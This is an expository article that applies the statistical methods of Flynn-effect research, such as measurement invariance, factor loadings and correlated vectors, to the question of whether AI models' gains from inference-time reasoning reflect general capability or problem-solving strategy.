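# Do Gains from Inference-Time Reasoning Reflect General Capability or Strategy? A Test by the Methods of Flynn Effect Research

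## Inference-time reasoning, the Flynn effect and the question they share

Inference-time reasoning is the computation an AI model uses to work through a problem between receiving the question and giving its final answer. The model writes out its working first, sometimes at great length, and its scores on many tests rise steeply. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review with contributions from more than 100 independent experts, the technique has brought particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science.

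Such gains may mean that a model is more capable in general when it reasons, and so would do better on almost any intellectual task. Or they may mean only that it has a better way of tackling some kinds of task, while its other abilities stay the same. Psychologists spent decades on a similar question. Average IQ scores rose from one generation to the next through most of the twentieth century, a rise known as the Flynn effect, and researchers disagreed about whether people had become more intelligent or just better at the sort of problem that IQ tests contain. The statistical methods they used to distinguish these explanations need little more than a table of test takers and their scores, so researchers can also try them on AI models.

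### Benchmarks, chains of thought and thinking levels

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. AIME 2024, for example, consists of the problems from that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. Every answer is a number, so a program can score them. Other benchmarks need judges. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes GDPval-AA, a set of 220 knowledge-work tasks in which a panel compares the files that different models produce, two at a time.

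Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, also combines benchmarks into a single Intelligence Index. The version described in June (Artificial Analysis, 2026) was a weighted average of ten scores. The firm chose the weights, giving 20% to GDPval-AA and 6% to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A large gain on two or three benchmarks can therefore raise the index as much as a small gain on all ten. On an earlier version of the index, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 55 with reasoning off and 71 with it on. The model generated 7.4 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) with reasoning off and 160 million with it on.

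Most of those additional tokens form chains of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes out before answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates them with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A system without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and defended this by explaining that a white cube looks dark in coffee. A reasoning system considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them with the lines of the riddle, and settled on a coffee bean. The systems differed in how many candidates they considered before answering, and nothing in the two responses suggests that the reasoning system knew more about coffee.

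There are two ways to get a model to do this, and the older is to ask for it in the prompt. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put a few worked examples into the prompt, each with its steps spelled out. With eight examples, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, reached the best accuracy then known on a benchmark of mathematical word problems. Other researchers found that the instruction "Let's think step by step" also helps, even without examples. Prompting does not change the model's weights, the numbers in which it stores what it has learned.

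Reasoning training changes the weights. It is a form of reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers and so teaches a model to reason at length productively. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, sets out one version in detail. For each question the model produces sixteen attempts, and a program checks every final answer. The procedure then takes each attempt's reward, subtracts the average of the sixteen, and divides by their standard deviation:

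advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose four attempts are right and earn 1, while twelve are wrong and earn 0. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then adjusts the weights to make the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. A second reward, which counts as much as the one for a correct answer, goes to attempts that put their working between the proper markers. Apart from this format requirement, the procedure doesn't specify what good working looks like.

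DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version of the model that learned in this way alone, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024 during training. Its answers grew longer throughout, and it increasingly checked its own steps and tried alternative routes. *DeepSeek-R1* credits the training with "improved reasoning strategies" and also with the potential to unlock "higher levels of capabilities". It does not distinguish between the two, so its wording leaves open what kind of change this was.

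Once a model has had such training, its users can usually choose how much it reasons. This setting is generally called the thinking level, though some developers use other names, such as "effort". Anthropic's *Effort*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, lists five levels from low to max. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* adds that a model skips reasoning on simple tasks at the low level and has no limit on the length of its reasoning at max. At every level, the model determines for each request whether to reason at all. Dubach's *Finding the Performance–Cost–Speed Sweet Spot With LLMs* compiles Intelligence Index scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at five levels. From the lowest level to the highest, the scores were 51, 56, 57, 59 and 61, and the estimated cost per task rose from 18 cents to 95 cents.

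Thinking levels give experimenters only loose control over how much a model reasons. Anthropic calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and it affects the final text and the use of outside tools as well as the reasoning. The same label can also mean different things on different models. For example, "high" on Claude Sonnet 5.5 does not produce the same amount of reasoning as "high" on Claude Sonnet 5. On some recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, users cannot turn reasoning off, so experiments can only compare less reasoning with more.

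### The rise in IQ scores

An IQ score measures a person's performance relative to a reference sample. Test publishers set the sample's average at 100 and its standard deviation at 15, which puts about two thirds of people between 85 and 115. Each time they revise a test, they draw a new sample and set its average at 100 again, which hides any change in the population's performance. Researchers can detect such a change when the same people take both an old and a new version, or when an institution gives the same test for decades. The Dutch army gave draftees the same test of abstract pattern puzzles for decades, and those who took it in 1982 scored about 20 IQ points above those who took it in 1952.

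James Flynn, after whom the effect is named, brought such records together in two papers in 1984 and 1987. The largest synthesis since then, Pietschnig and Voracek's *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (2015), pooled 271 samples with almost four million people from 31 countries. It found an average gain of 0.28 IQ points a year between 1909 and 2013, or roughly 30 points in all.

The gains differed by type of test. Fluid tests pose problems that require almost no prior knowledge, such as finding the next number in a series. Crystallized tests measure knowledge, such as the capital of a country or the meaning of a word. Pietschnig and Voracek put the yearly gain at 0.41 points on fluid tests and 0.21 on crystallized ones. One might have expected the reverse, since children stayed in school longer as the century went on and schools teach vocabulary and facts.

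It is less clear whether the rise has slowed. In the same synthesis, crystallized gains fell from 0.30 points a year to 0.04 after 1987, and fluid gains roughly halved after 1985. A 2014 meta-analysis by Trahan and colleagues found gains of 2.93 points per decade on the Stanford–Binet and Wechsler tests, with no sign of a decline. The two reviews cover different tests and countries, which may explain why they disagree.

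Flynn's puzzle comes from taking these numbers literally. A gain of 20 points would place the average Dutch draftee of 1982 in about the top tenth of the draftees of 1952. Extending the trend back to 1900 gives the average person of that year a score between 50 and 70 by modern norms, in or near the range psychologists associate with intellectual disability. Yet people did not seem so much cleverer than their grandparents, who had plainly managed their lives. In 1987 Flynn concluded that the tests measured only a minor kind of abstract problem solving. He argued that if intelligence itself had risen so far, there should have been a cultural renaissance that nobody could overlook.

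He later moved away from that position. In his 2007 book *What Is Intelligence?* he argued that modern life had accustomed people to sorting the world into abstract categories and reasoning about hypothetical cases. Asked what a dog and a rabbit have in common, a person today answers that both are mammals. Someone in 1900 was more likely to answer that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, which is sensible but earns few marks. On this account, people had acquired a new habit of thought that was also useful outside the test room, but the change fell well short of a general increase in brainpower.

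AI research has a similar puzzle. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which benchmark results often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice. The parallel is limited because the gap has several causes. For instance, some models have seen the test questions during training, which can inflate a score whether or not the model reasons.

### What a general factor is

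No single test can measure whether people became cleverer all round. But people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look nothing alike. Psychologists account for this with a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes directly and that researchers infer from the pattern of scores on several tests. This latent variable is called the general factor, or g. A test's g loading is how strongly its scores depend on g.

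To see how this applies to gains, suppose a number-series test has a loading of 0.8 on the general factor and a test of copying symbols at speed has a loading of 0.4. Someone one standard deviation above average on the general factor should then score, on average, 0.8 standard deviations above the mean in number series and 0.4 above it in copying. If a later generation gains 0.8 on number series and 0.4 on copying, a rise of one standard deviation in the general factor explains both gains. If it gains 0.2 on number series and 0.9 on copying, no single rise in the general factor can explain both, because the first gain would require a rise of a quarter of a standard deviation and the second a rise of more than two. Something specific to copying must have changed, perhaps practice with forms and keyboards.

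The general factor describes how people's scores on different tests correlate at one time. Those scores need not move together over decades, and in the Flynn effect they did not. Flynn called this one of the paradoxes of the rise in scores, because intelligence looked like a single ability when psychologists compared individuals but like several when they compared generations. Loadings can be calculated the same way when the test takers are AI models and the tests are benchmarks, though researchers disagree about what the resulting factor means.

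### Three comparisons

Discussions of what reasoning adds to AI often run together three comparisons that have different human counterparts.

The simplest comparison takes one model and turns its reasoning off and on, or up and down, while the weights and the test stay the same. The scores of Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol above are of this kind. The human counterpart is one person taking a test after coaching, for a second time, or with a longer time limit. Children who retake the same IQ test usually gain five or six points, and few would take that for a growth in intelligence. The longer time limit is probably the closest match, because coaching and practice change the person, while a model is unchanged once its reasoning is switched off again. Unlike Flynn effect research, this comparison is a true experiment, because the same test taker appears under both conditions and only one thing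 differs.

Comparing a model before and after reasoning training is closer to measuring the effect of schooling, because training changes the model lastingly. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rise from 15.6% to 77.9% partly reflects such a change, but the trained model also writes far more before it answers. Late in training, the developers doubled the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports that accuracy jumped as a result. Some of the gain therefore came from extra time. Separating the two effects would require testing the untrained and trained models, each with short and with long working.

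The gains between successive generations of models are the closest thing in AI to the Flynn effect. A new model usually differs from its predecessor in size, training data and training methods at once, much as Dutch 18-year-olds born in 1964 differed from those born in 1934 in schooling, family size, nutrition and much else. Both comparisons are between different individuals, and nobody can remove one cause to see how much of the gain remains. Longer reasoning is only one of the differences between model generations. Anthropic tells developers in a guide that Claude Fable 5 at its lower thinking levels often outperforms earlier models at the second-highest level. The guide gives no figures, but if the claim is right, much of the newer model's gain would remain even with less reasoning.

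The methods of Flynn effect research are therefore more useful here than its findings. The methods suit all three comparisons, because each produces two sets of scores to compare. The findings concern generations of people, so they are weak evidence about what happens when someone raises the thinking level of a single model.

### What would make each answer false

Loose definitions make both answers trivially true. If "general capability" means a higher average over many benchmarks, any rise in the Intelligence Index counts as a rise in general capability. Similarly, no experiment could show that a gain from reasoning wasn't a gain in strategy if "strategy" means whatever a model does in its chain of thought.

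A stricter definition ties general capability to the general factor. A gain is general to the extent that a rise in that factor accounts for it, using loadings estimated beforehand and not adjusted to fit the gain. If the gains from reasoning are general in this sense, they should be proportional to the tests' loadings, even on tests unlike the mathematics and coding problems used in reasoning training. A model with reasoning on should also do about as well on each test as a model with the same general level and reasoning off, which is roughly what psychologists check when they test for measurement invariance. If gains on a few kinds of task exceed what the loadings predict, at least the excess is not general.

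A strategy gain comes from tackling tasks differently or putting more effort into them, not from a higher general factor. Its size should depend on how much intermediate steps help with a task. They help a great deal with a long multiplication but hardly at all with recalling the date of a battle, since a model that never learned the date cannot work it out. So the strategy answer predicts a large gain on the multiplication and almost none on the date, even if the two tests have the same loading on the general factor. The strategy answer would be wrong if tests of recall or perception gained as much as their loadings predict from a rise in the general factor.

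The fact that the gain from reasoning disappears when reasoning is switched off doesn't show whether the gain reflects general capability or strategy, because it would disappear by construction in either case. Uneven gains don't settle the question either. Mathematics may have gained most because it rewards written steps or because mathematical benchmarks have high loadings, and we can't tell which without knowing the loadings.

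Both answers can also be partly right, with the general factor explaining part of a gain and strategy the rest, as some researchers concluded about IQ. Or both could be ill-posed, if the general factor in AI models turns out to merely reflect the choice of models and benchmarks. A gain from strategy is still a real gain. A model that solves a chemistry problem only after an hour of working has still solved it, which matters to anyone concerned with what the model can do with the answer.

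## How measurement invariance is tested, and what it showed about rising IQ scores

Measurement invariance holds when test takers with the same latent ability have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. It can fail when a question becomes dated. Suppose a vocabulary test from 1950 asks what a "wireless" is and accepts only "a radio". An army recruit in 2020 may know as many words as a recruit in 1950 did and still get this one wrong, so the later generation would look less able on that question than it is.

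Researchers can't observe latent ability directly, so they model how it produces scores, fit the model to both generations together, and check whether the same values work for both. When the scores come from whole tests, the usual method is multi-group confirmatory factor analysis. "Confirmatory" means researchers decide beforehand which tests depend on which latent variable.

### The factor model

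The method rests on one equation:

y = τ + Λη + ε

Here y is the list of one person's scores on the tests. The intercepts, τ (tau), are the scores expected from someone at a fixed reference level of the latent variable, usually the average of the earlier generation. The person's level on the latent variable is η (eta). The loadings, Λ (capital lambda), convert that level into points on each test. The residuals, ε (epsilon), are the parts of the scores that the latent variable does not account for. If a model has several latent variables, or factors, η becomes a list and Λ a table with a row for each test and a column for each factor.

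If a number-series test has an intercept of 20 points and a loading of 5, someone at the reference level should score 20, and someone one standard deviation higher should score 25. If the second person scores 27, the residual is 2. It may come from luck, such as a good guess, or from a lasting skill at number series that doesn't help with anything else.

When a whole generation acquires such a skill, however, the residuals cannot account for the shared improvement, because they average zero within each group by definition. If the skill raises scores on only one test, it raises that test's intercept. Coaching, practice and familiarity with a type of puzzle would all appear in the model this way, which is why the argument over the Flynn effect is largely about intercepts.

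### Four levels of invariance

Researchers add requirements one at a time and check after each whether the model still fits the data.

Psychologists first compare the pattern of loadings across the two generations. The same tests must depend on the same factors in both, which is called configural invariance. If arithmetic depended on a reasoning factor in 1950 but on a memory factor in 2000, comparing the generations would make little sense and the analysis would stop there.

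The next requirement is that each loading has the same value in both generations (metric invariance). If a loading differs, the test separates strong from weak performers more sharply in one generation than in the other. The score difference between two equally able people from different generations then depends on their ability, so no single number describes how much easier or harder the test has become.

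Researchers then require equal intercepts (scalar invariance) but let the generations differ in their average level on the factor. A little algebra shows why this step matters so much. Because residuals average zero, a generation's average score on a test is the test's intercept plus its loading times the generation's average level on the factor. Subtracting the earlier average from the later one, with equal loadings, gives:

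mean gain = change in intercept + loading × rise in the factor

If the intercepts are equal as well, the middle term vanishes:

mean gain = loading × rise in the factor

The rise in the factor, a single number, must now account for the gain on every test. This is demanding because a battery of ten tests has ten gains that the one number must fit.

The final requirement is equal residual variances (strict invariance). Two generations could have the same expected score at every level of ability while the later one's scores vary more, perhaps because its members guess more. This would violate invariance, which requires the whole distribution of scores at each level of ability to be the same. Equal loadings and intercepts are enough for comparing averages.

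Deciding whether a model still fits takes some judgement. The chi-square statistic measures how far the averages and correlations in the data are from those the model implies. In a sample of many thousands, even differences too small to matter will be statistically significant. Many researchers therefore rely on the comparative fit index, which is 1 for a perfect fit, and accept a new requirement if the index falls by no more than 0.01. That limit is a convention, so two careful analysts can reach different conclusions from the same data.

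### An invented example with four tests

The example in the previous section used a number-series test with a loading of 0.8 and a symbol-copying test with a loading of 0.4. This section extends it with a verbal-analogies test with a loading of 0.9 and an arithmetic test with a loading of 0.6. In the extended example, the general factor rises by one standard deviation between two generations. All figures are in standard deviations.

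| Test | Loading | Gain predicted from the factor | Observed gain | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal analogies | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Number series | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Arithmetic | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Symbol copying | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The rise in the factor exactly explains the gains on the first three tests. On symbol copying, it explains 0.4 standard deviations of the gain, and the other 0.8 is a shift in the intercept. Someone from the later generation would score 0.8 standard deviations higher on that test than an equally able person from the earlier one.

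If the analyst requires equal intercepts anyway, a plain least-squares fit puts the rise in the factor at 1.16. This implies gains of 1.05, 0.93 and 0.70 on the first three tests, which are all too high, and 0.46 on symbol copying, which is far too low. The equal-intercepts requirement therefore fails, and symbol copying alone has inflated the estimate of how much the general factor rose.

The usual remedy is partial invariance, in which the analyst lets the intercept of symbol copying differ between the generations and keeps the other three equal. This recovers the correct rise of 1.0. The average gain of 0.875 on the four tests then consists of 0.675 from the factor and 0.2 from the change specific to copying. A cruder technique, the method of correlated vectors, only measures whether gains are larger on tests with higher loadings. Here it would give a negative correlation, although most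 of the gain comes from the factor.

To use partial invariance, an analyst must decide which tests to trust. Suppose the analyst trusted symbol copying. Its gain of 1.2 would imply a rise of three standard deviations in the factor, and the other three tests would then need downward shifts of 1.8, 1.6 and 1.2. This account would fit the gains as well as the first. Analysts prefer the first because it needs one shift instead of three, which is reasonable as long as most tests in the battery have kept their meaning. With only two or three tests, the choice can become arbitrary.

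### Five reanalyses of IQ gains

*Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* (Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues, 2004) applied the method to five intelligence tests. It compared earlier and later groups of Dutch adults (late 1960s and late 1990s), Danish draftees (1988 and 1998), Dutch secondary-school students (mid-1980s and mid-1990s), Dutch children (early 1980s and early 1990s) and Estonian children (mid-1930s and late 1990s). If a test is invariant, increases in the latent variables it is meant to measure explain the gains in its scores. None of the five tests met all the requirements for invariance.

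The Dutch adults had taken the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a battery of about a dozen short subtests. Wicherts and colleagues used a model with three factors instead of a single general one. Equal loadings held, so the subtests seemed to depend on the same abilities to the same degree in both periods. Equal intercepts did not hold, and the misfit was clearest for Similarities, which asks what two things have in common, and Comprehension, which asks for explanations of social customs and everyday practice.

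The misfit on Similarities agrees well with Flynn's later account. The question about a dog and a rabbit is the type used in that subtest. A generation could get into the habit of sorting things into abstract categories and improve on Similarities without improving as much on other verbal tests. The analysis itself shows only that scores on the two subtests did not change in line with the rest.

Even with the intercepts of Similarities and Comprehension free to differ, the later sample scored higher on all three factors, so in this battery a sizeable part of the rise looks like improvement in broad abilities. This doesn't show whether the general factor, g, rose, because three separate improvements with separate causes would lift all three factors just as a rise in g would.

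The Estonian comparison failed at an earlier step, the test for equal loadings. The children had taken a version of the National Intelligence Tests, an American battery from around 1920, and its subtests related to the underlying ability differently in the 1990s than in the 1930s. Because the two generations' scores do not measure quite the same thing, comparing them cannot clearly establish how far the ability rose.

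*Comparability of IQ scores over time* (2009) confirmed the problem with three cohorts of Estonian students, 2,173 in total, who took the test in 1933–36, 1997–98 and 2006. Scores rose by 0.79 standard deviations, or about 12 IQ points, over 72 years, with 0.16 standard deviations of that gain in the last eight years. The test again fell short of strict invariance, and the study concluded that the meaning of both the subtests and the g score had changed. It attributed this to the time between measurements and to changes in society and education. If that is right, comparisons over a few years should be safer than comparisons over a lifetime, although the results from the Danish draftees show that even ten years can be too long.

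### Norwegian conscripts

Revised tests or unusual samples complicate most long-run comparisons of IQ scores. Norway's data largely avoid both problems because its armed forces have given young men the same test every year since 1954. The test covers figure matrices (completing a pattern of shapes), word similarities, and mathematical reasoning. Scores rose until 1993 and then fell, and researchers have cited them as evidence for both the Flynn effect and its reversal.

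Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025), in *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, asked whether these trends reflected a change in general ability. Besides multi-group factor analysis, they used a model that includes time as a variable. In such a model, time can affect a test score through the general factor, or it can affect a single test directly:

score = intercept + loading × factor + direct effect of time + residual

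If time affects scores only through the factor, its direct effect on every test is zero. A positive direct effect on figure matrices would mean that later cohorts did better on matrices than earlier cohorts with the same general ability.

Nordmo and colleagues found that figure matrices accounted for most of the rise, and that word comprehension and numerical reasoning accounted for most of the later decline. They did not find that a change in the general factor explained the trend in either period. Cremieux's blog post *The Demise of the Flynn Effect*, which appears to describe the same study, reports that the loadings varied over the years and that every attempt to make the intercepts equal gave an unacceptable fit. The tests' reliability had also changed, which ruled out strict invariance.

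The result is strong evidence against a simple general rise. If only the general factor had risen, scores on all three tests would have improved in proportion to their loadings. Mathematics scores did not, and they ended up lower than in 1957, according to RiotIQ's *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, a forum summary of the study.

Cremieux concludes that the population's intelligence has barely changed and that correcting for incomparable scores tends to make the Flynn effect disappear. The Dutch data do not support a claim that broad, since gains remained after the correction. The three Norwegian tests also do not rule out a general rise concealed by other changes. According to the forum summary, the authors suggest that scores later declined because some words in the test became antiquated and schools moved from calculation by hand to mathematical concepts. These changes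 would lower scores on two of the three tests without any loss of ability. If they began before 1993, they could have hidden part of a real improvement.

There are two ways to decide which tests to trust. One is to treat the mathematics and word tests as steady and matrices as the exception, and the other is to treat matrices as the better guide and assume the other two tests became harder. The first is the simpler account of the years before 1993, when matrices scores moved most, but the three averages alone do not rule out the second. RiotIQ concludes more cautiously that one cannot say whether the young men of 1993 were smarter than their parents or their children, and a failure of invariance cannot by itself establish more than that.

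### Single questions and guessing

The same reasoning applies to single questions as well as to subtests. A question shows differential item functioning if it is easier or harder for one group than for another of equal ability, as the question about the wireless was. One such question has little effect on the total score in a test of sixty, but many that favor the same group can distort it.

Researchers usually look for such questions with item response theory, a family of models that place people's ability and questions' difficulty on one scale. In a common version, the chance of a correct answer is:

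P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the person's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The number a measures how sharply the question separates people just below that difficulty from people just above it, so it has the same role as a loading. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If a is 1 and the difficulty rises by one unit between generations, the chance for an equally able person falls to 27%.

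An analyst can estimate a and b separately in each generation and look for questions on which they differ. The questions on which a and b match then link the two scales, as the three well-behaved tests did in the invented example. *An item-level examination of the Flynn effect* (2013) checked every question in each subtest for invariance before placing the abilities of Estonian students from 1934 and 2006 on a common scale.

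Revised tests cause a related problem. A standard way to measure the Flynn effect is to give the same people an old and a new version of a test, but publishers may have rewritten much of it in between. *Flynn effects are biased by differential item functioning over time* compared the questions shared by the 1989, 1999 and 2009 French versions of the Wechsler adult scale and found that differential item functioning distorted the estimates of the gains. A gain or loss on such a test therefore mixes changes in people with changes in the difficulty of the questions that were kept.

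Guessing is one possible cause of differential item functioning, and it is closer to strategy than to culture. In the 1980s the psychologist Christopher Brand suggested that later generations scored higher partly because they were readier to guess. On a multiple-choice test that doesn't deduct marks for errors, guessing is always better than leaving a blank, so a generation that has learned this will score higher without any rise in ability.

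Guessing should also produce a recognisable pattern in the data. If a person has a 50% chance of knowing the answer to a four-option question, guessing blindly when they don't know it raises their chance of getting it right to 62.5%. On a harder question, where they have a 12% chance of knowing the answer, guessing raises it to 34%. Because guessing helps more on harder questions, those questions appear to have become easier by more than the rise in ability can explain.

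*Changes in test-taking patterns over time* (Must and Must, 2013) directly compared the blanks and errors of 890 Estonian students from 1933–36 with those of 913 from 2006. Averaged over the subtests, unanswered questions fell by one standard deviation. Correct answers rose by 0.86 standard deviations, and wrong answers rose by 0.30.

The increase in wrong answers is the most informative figure. If students had become more able but attempted the same questions as before, they would have made fewer mistakes. They evidently attempted more questions, either because they worked faster or because they were more willing to guess. It is harder to tell from these averages how much this contributed to the rise in correct answers. With four options, blind guessing produces an average of three wrong answers for every right one. But the rise in wrong answers (0.30) and the rise in correct answers (0.86)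 are each expressed in their own standard deviations, so subtracting a third of the first from the second would not correct for guessing.

Other researchers have given guessing a partial role. Woodley, te Nijenhuis and colleagues (2014), in *Controlling for increased guessing enhances the independence of the Flynn effect*, attribute the rise in scores to at least two sources, guessing, which they call the Brand effect, and an authentic gain from better environments. Pietschnig, Tran and Voracek (2013), in *Item-response theory modeling of IQ gains (the Flynn effect) on crystallized intelligence*, give "perhaps" as their verdict on Brand's hypothesis in the subtitle. Even if the hypothesis is right, guessing cannot explain the whole rise, because more guessing on hard multiple-choice questions has no obvious bearing on tests where people must produce the answer themselves.

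### Tests on which invariance held

Some comparisons do pass, most clearly the one in *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population* (Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues, 2024). It used data from 19,474 German students aged about 15 who took part in PISA, the international school assessment, in 2012, 2018 or 2022. They had 14 minutes for 16 puzzles, each a sequence of geometric figures with two elements missing. Students chose each missing element from three options and had to get both right, so a blind guess succeeded one time in nine. Brand's explanation could therefore account for less of a score change here than on most multiple-choice tests.

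For questions marked right or wrong, a threshold replaces the intercept. The threshold is the level a person's underlying performance must reach for a correct answer. In the study's starting model, thresholds and loadings were equal for all three cohorts. The fit index was 0.968, towards the lower end of the range for the cohorts taken separately (0.965 to 0.981). Adding equal residual variances lowered it to 0.964, a drop of 0.004, which is well within the conventional limit of 0.01. Oberleiter and colleagues concluded that the test was fully invariant and that the change in scores was a genuine change in ability.

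Students in 2022 were 0.34 standard deviations below those of 2012 on the latent variable, a decline of about five IQ points. The decline surprised the authors because earlier generations had made their largest gains on figural reasoning tasks. One of several explanations they offer is that the Flynn effect is reversing more widely.

Measurement invariance is much easier to satisfy on one type of puzzle than on a varied battery. The latent variable in the German study is skill at figural reasoning, which may have fallen because general ability fell or because teenagers had less practice with such patterns. The invariance test cannot distinguish these explanations, because a change in practice that affected all 16 puzzles alike would look like a change in the latent variable.

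*Inconsistent Flynn effect patterns may be due to a decreasing positive manifold* reports on two German-speaking samples totaling 1,267 people. It shows that the correlations between tests can change substantially even when each test remains measurement invariant. Psychologists infer a general factor from the pattern of these correlations, called the positive manifold. Six subscales were each measurement invariant between 2005 and 2024, and scores rose in all the domains they covered, but the general factor they shared became substantially weaker.

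A rise on every subscale is not necessarily a rise in general ability, because a group's averages can go up on six subscales for six different reasons, and the people who improve most on one need not be those who improve most on another. Oberleiter and colleagues suggest that modern life rewards specialisation, so that people develop particular abilities further and the links between abilities loosen, though they call their evidence for this tentative. Whatever the cause, invariance within each subscale does not establish whether the rise was general, and the weaker general factor is evidence against a general rise.

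### Causes and proportional strategies

A failed test of invariance shows that something besides the common factors changed, but it does not identify the cause. An intercept may rise because people have learned a new way to approach a puzzle, video games have made its shapes familiar, schools teach the material earlier, or people guess more. Fox and Mitchum (2012) cite failures of invariance to support their view that rising scores reflect a kind of know-how, an approach to problem solving that spreads only in relatively modern cultures. For tests without multiple-choice answers, that view is more plausible than a change in guessing. But the failures are as compatible with several rival explanations as they are with know-how. To choose between them, researchers need other evidence, such as counts of wrong answers or records of how people work through a problem.

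Passing the invariance test is also ambiguous. In the example of the four invented tests, the general factor could stay the same while the later generation adopts the habit of checking each answer before moving on. If the habit happened to add 0.45 to verbal analogies, 0.40 to number series, 0.30 to arithmetic and 0.20 to symbol copying, each gain would be exactly half the test's loading. The model would then fit with equal loadings and intercepts, but its estimate of the general factor would wrongly rise by half a standard deviation. The mistake could not be detected from the average scores.

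The coincidence could plausibly occur, because tests with high loadings tend to be complex, and complex problems have more steps at which a person can slip. A habit of checking might well help most on the tests with the highest loadings. If it helps on every test in the battery in proportion to the test's loading, it has the same consequences there as a rise in general ability, and one could fairly count it as one. That argument fails for tests outside the battery, where the habit may not help at all.

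The remedy is to include tests on which the two explanations predict different results. On a vocabulary test with a loading of 0.8, for example, a rise of half a standard deviation in the general factor predicts a gain of 0.4 standard deviations. A habit of checking answers predicts almost no gain, because checking doesn't teach people words they don't know. If vocabulary scores don't rise, the assumption of equal intercepts will fail and reveal the habit. An analysis of reasoning in AI models depends on the same choice of tests, since a battery made up only of problems that reward written working could make a strategy look like general capability.

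The German data illustrate this difficulty. Scores fell by 0.34 standard deviations, 0.25 of it between 2012 and 2018, when the assessment also moved from paper to computers. Invariance excludes a format effect that made only some puzzles harder, but the scores would also pass the test if working on a screen made every puzzle harder in proportion to its loading. Invariance therefore does not exclude every effect of the new format, although Oberleiter and colleagues treat it as grounds for doing so. The smaller decline of 0.09 between 2018 and 2022 cannot have come from the switch, because both cohorts used computers.

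## Whether IQ gains follow the general factor: the evidence from g loadings

Testing measurement invariance requires a lot of data, including the correlations among all the tests in both generations. The method of correlated vectors requires only the gain and the g loading of each test, and it measures whether gains are larger on tests with higher loadings. Much of the published evidence on whether the Flynn effect is a rise in the general factor comes from this method.

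### From loadings to a correlation

A vector here is a list of numbers. The psychologist Arthur Jensen devised the method to test the hypothesis that general intelligence explains the average difference in test scores between Black and White Americans. That hypothesis is highly contentious, and much of the technical criticism of the method comes from research on it. Researchers who study the Flynn effect use the same method to compare generations.

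Dolan, Roorda and Wicherts (2004), in *Two failures of Spearman's hypothesis*, describe a four-step method for checking whether score differences between groups follow the general factor. The analyst first runs a factor analysis in each group to get every test's g loading, and then checks that the two sets of loadings are similar. Next, the analyst divides the difference between the groups' averages on each test by the standard deviation, which puts all the differences on one scale. Finally, the analyst correlates these standardized differences with the loadings. Researchers call a clearly positive correlation a Jensen effect.

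Under the factor model in the previous section, if only the general factor changed, the gain on each test would equal the test's loading times the rise in the factor. On a graph of gains against loadings, the tests would then lie on a straight line through zero, and the correlation would be +1. If people merely got better at a few particular tests, the correlation could take almost any value, and it would be negative if those tests had low loadings.

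Random error lowers a test's g loading. It also shrinks the test's standardized gain, because it adds to the spread of scores by which the analyst divides the raw gain. A battery of tests can therefore show a positive correlation between g loadings and gains solely because the tests differ in reliability, unless the analyst corrects for this.

### Gains between generations

Most studies of the Flynn effect find a zero or mildly negative correlation between IQ gains and g loadings. *The secular rise in IQs in the Netherlands* (te Nijenhuis and van der Flier, 2007) found small to modest negative correlations in two Dutch test batteries. Their later meta-analysis, *Is the Flynn effect on g?* (2013), combined all the studies that used at least seven subtests, which came to five papers with 11 data points and 16,663 people. It found a correlation of −0.38 after correcting for statistical artifacts,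 and differences between the studies did not seem to affect this result.

A correlation of −0.38 is far from the +1 that a purely general rise would produce. But it is less precise than the large number of people tested might imply, because each correlation is calculated across tests, not people. With seven subtests, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 in either direction to be statistically significant, however many people took them. Results therefore have to be pooled, and 11 data points is a small pool.

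Colom, Juan-Espinosa and García (2001) found the opposite in *The secular increase in test scores is a "Jensen effect"*. Spanish scores on the Differential Aptitude Tests rose between 1975 and 1995, and the researchers concluded that these gains did follow the general factor. The correlation between the gains and the tests' g loadings was +0.71, according to *The differentiation hypothesis and the Flynn effect*, by Juan-Espinosa, Cuevas and colleagues. Colom and his co-authors accepted that gains on crystallized tests, which measure knowledge, do not follow g, but argued that gains on fluid tests do.

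Flynn produced a similar reversal without new scores. J. Philippe Rushton had reported in 1999 that gains on the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children were unrelated to g. Flynn took the same gains but ranked the subtests by their correlation with Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which people choose the piece that completes a pattern of shapes, and found a positive relationship. Juan-Espinosa and colleagues object that this ranking favored tests of fluid intelligence.

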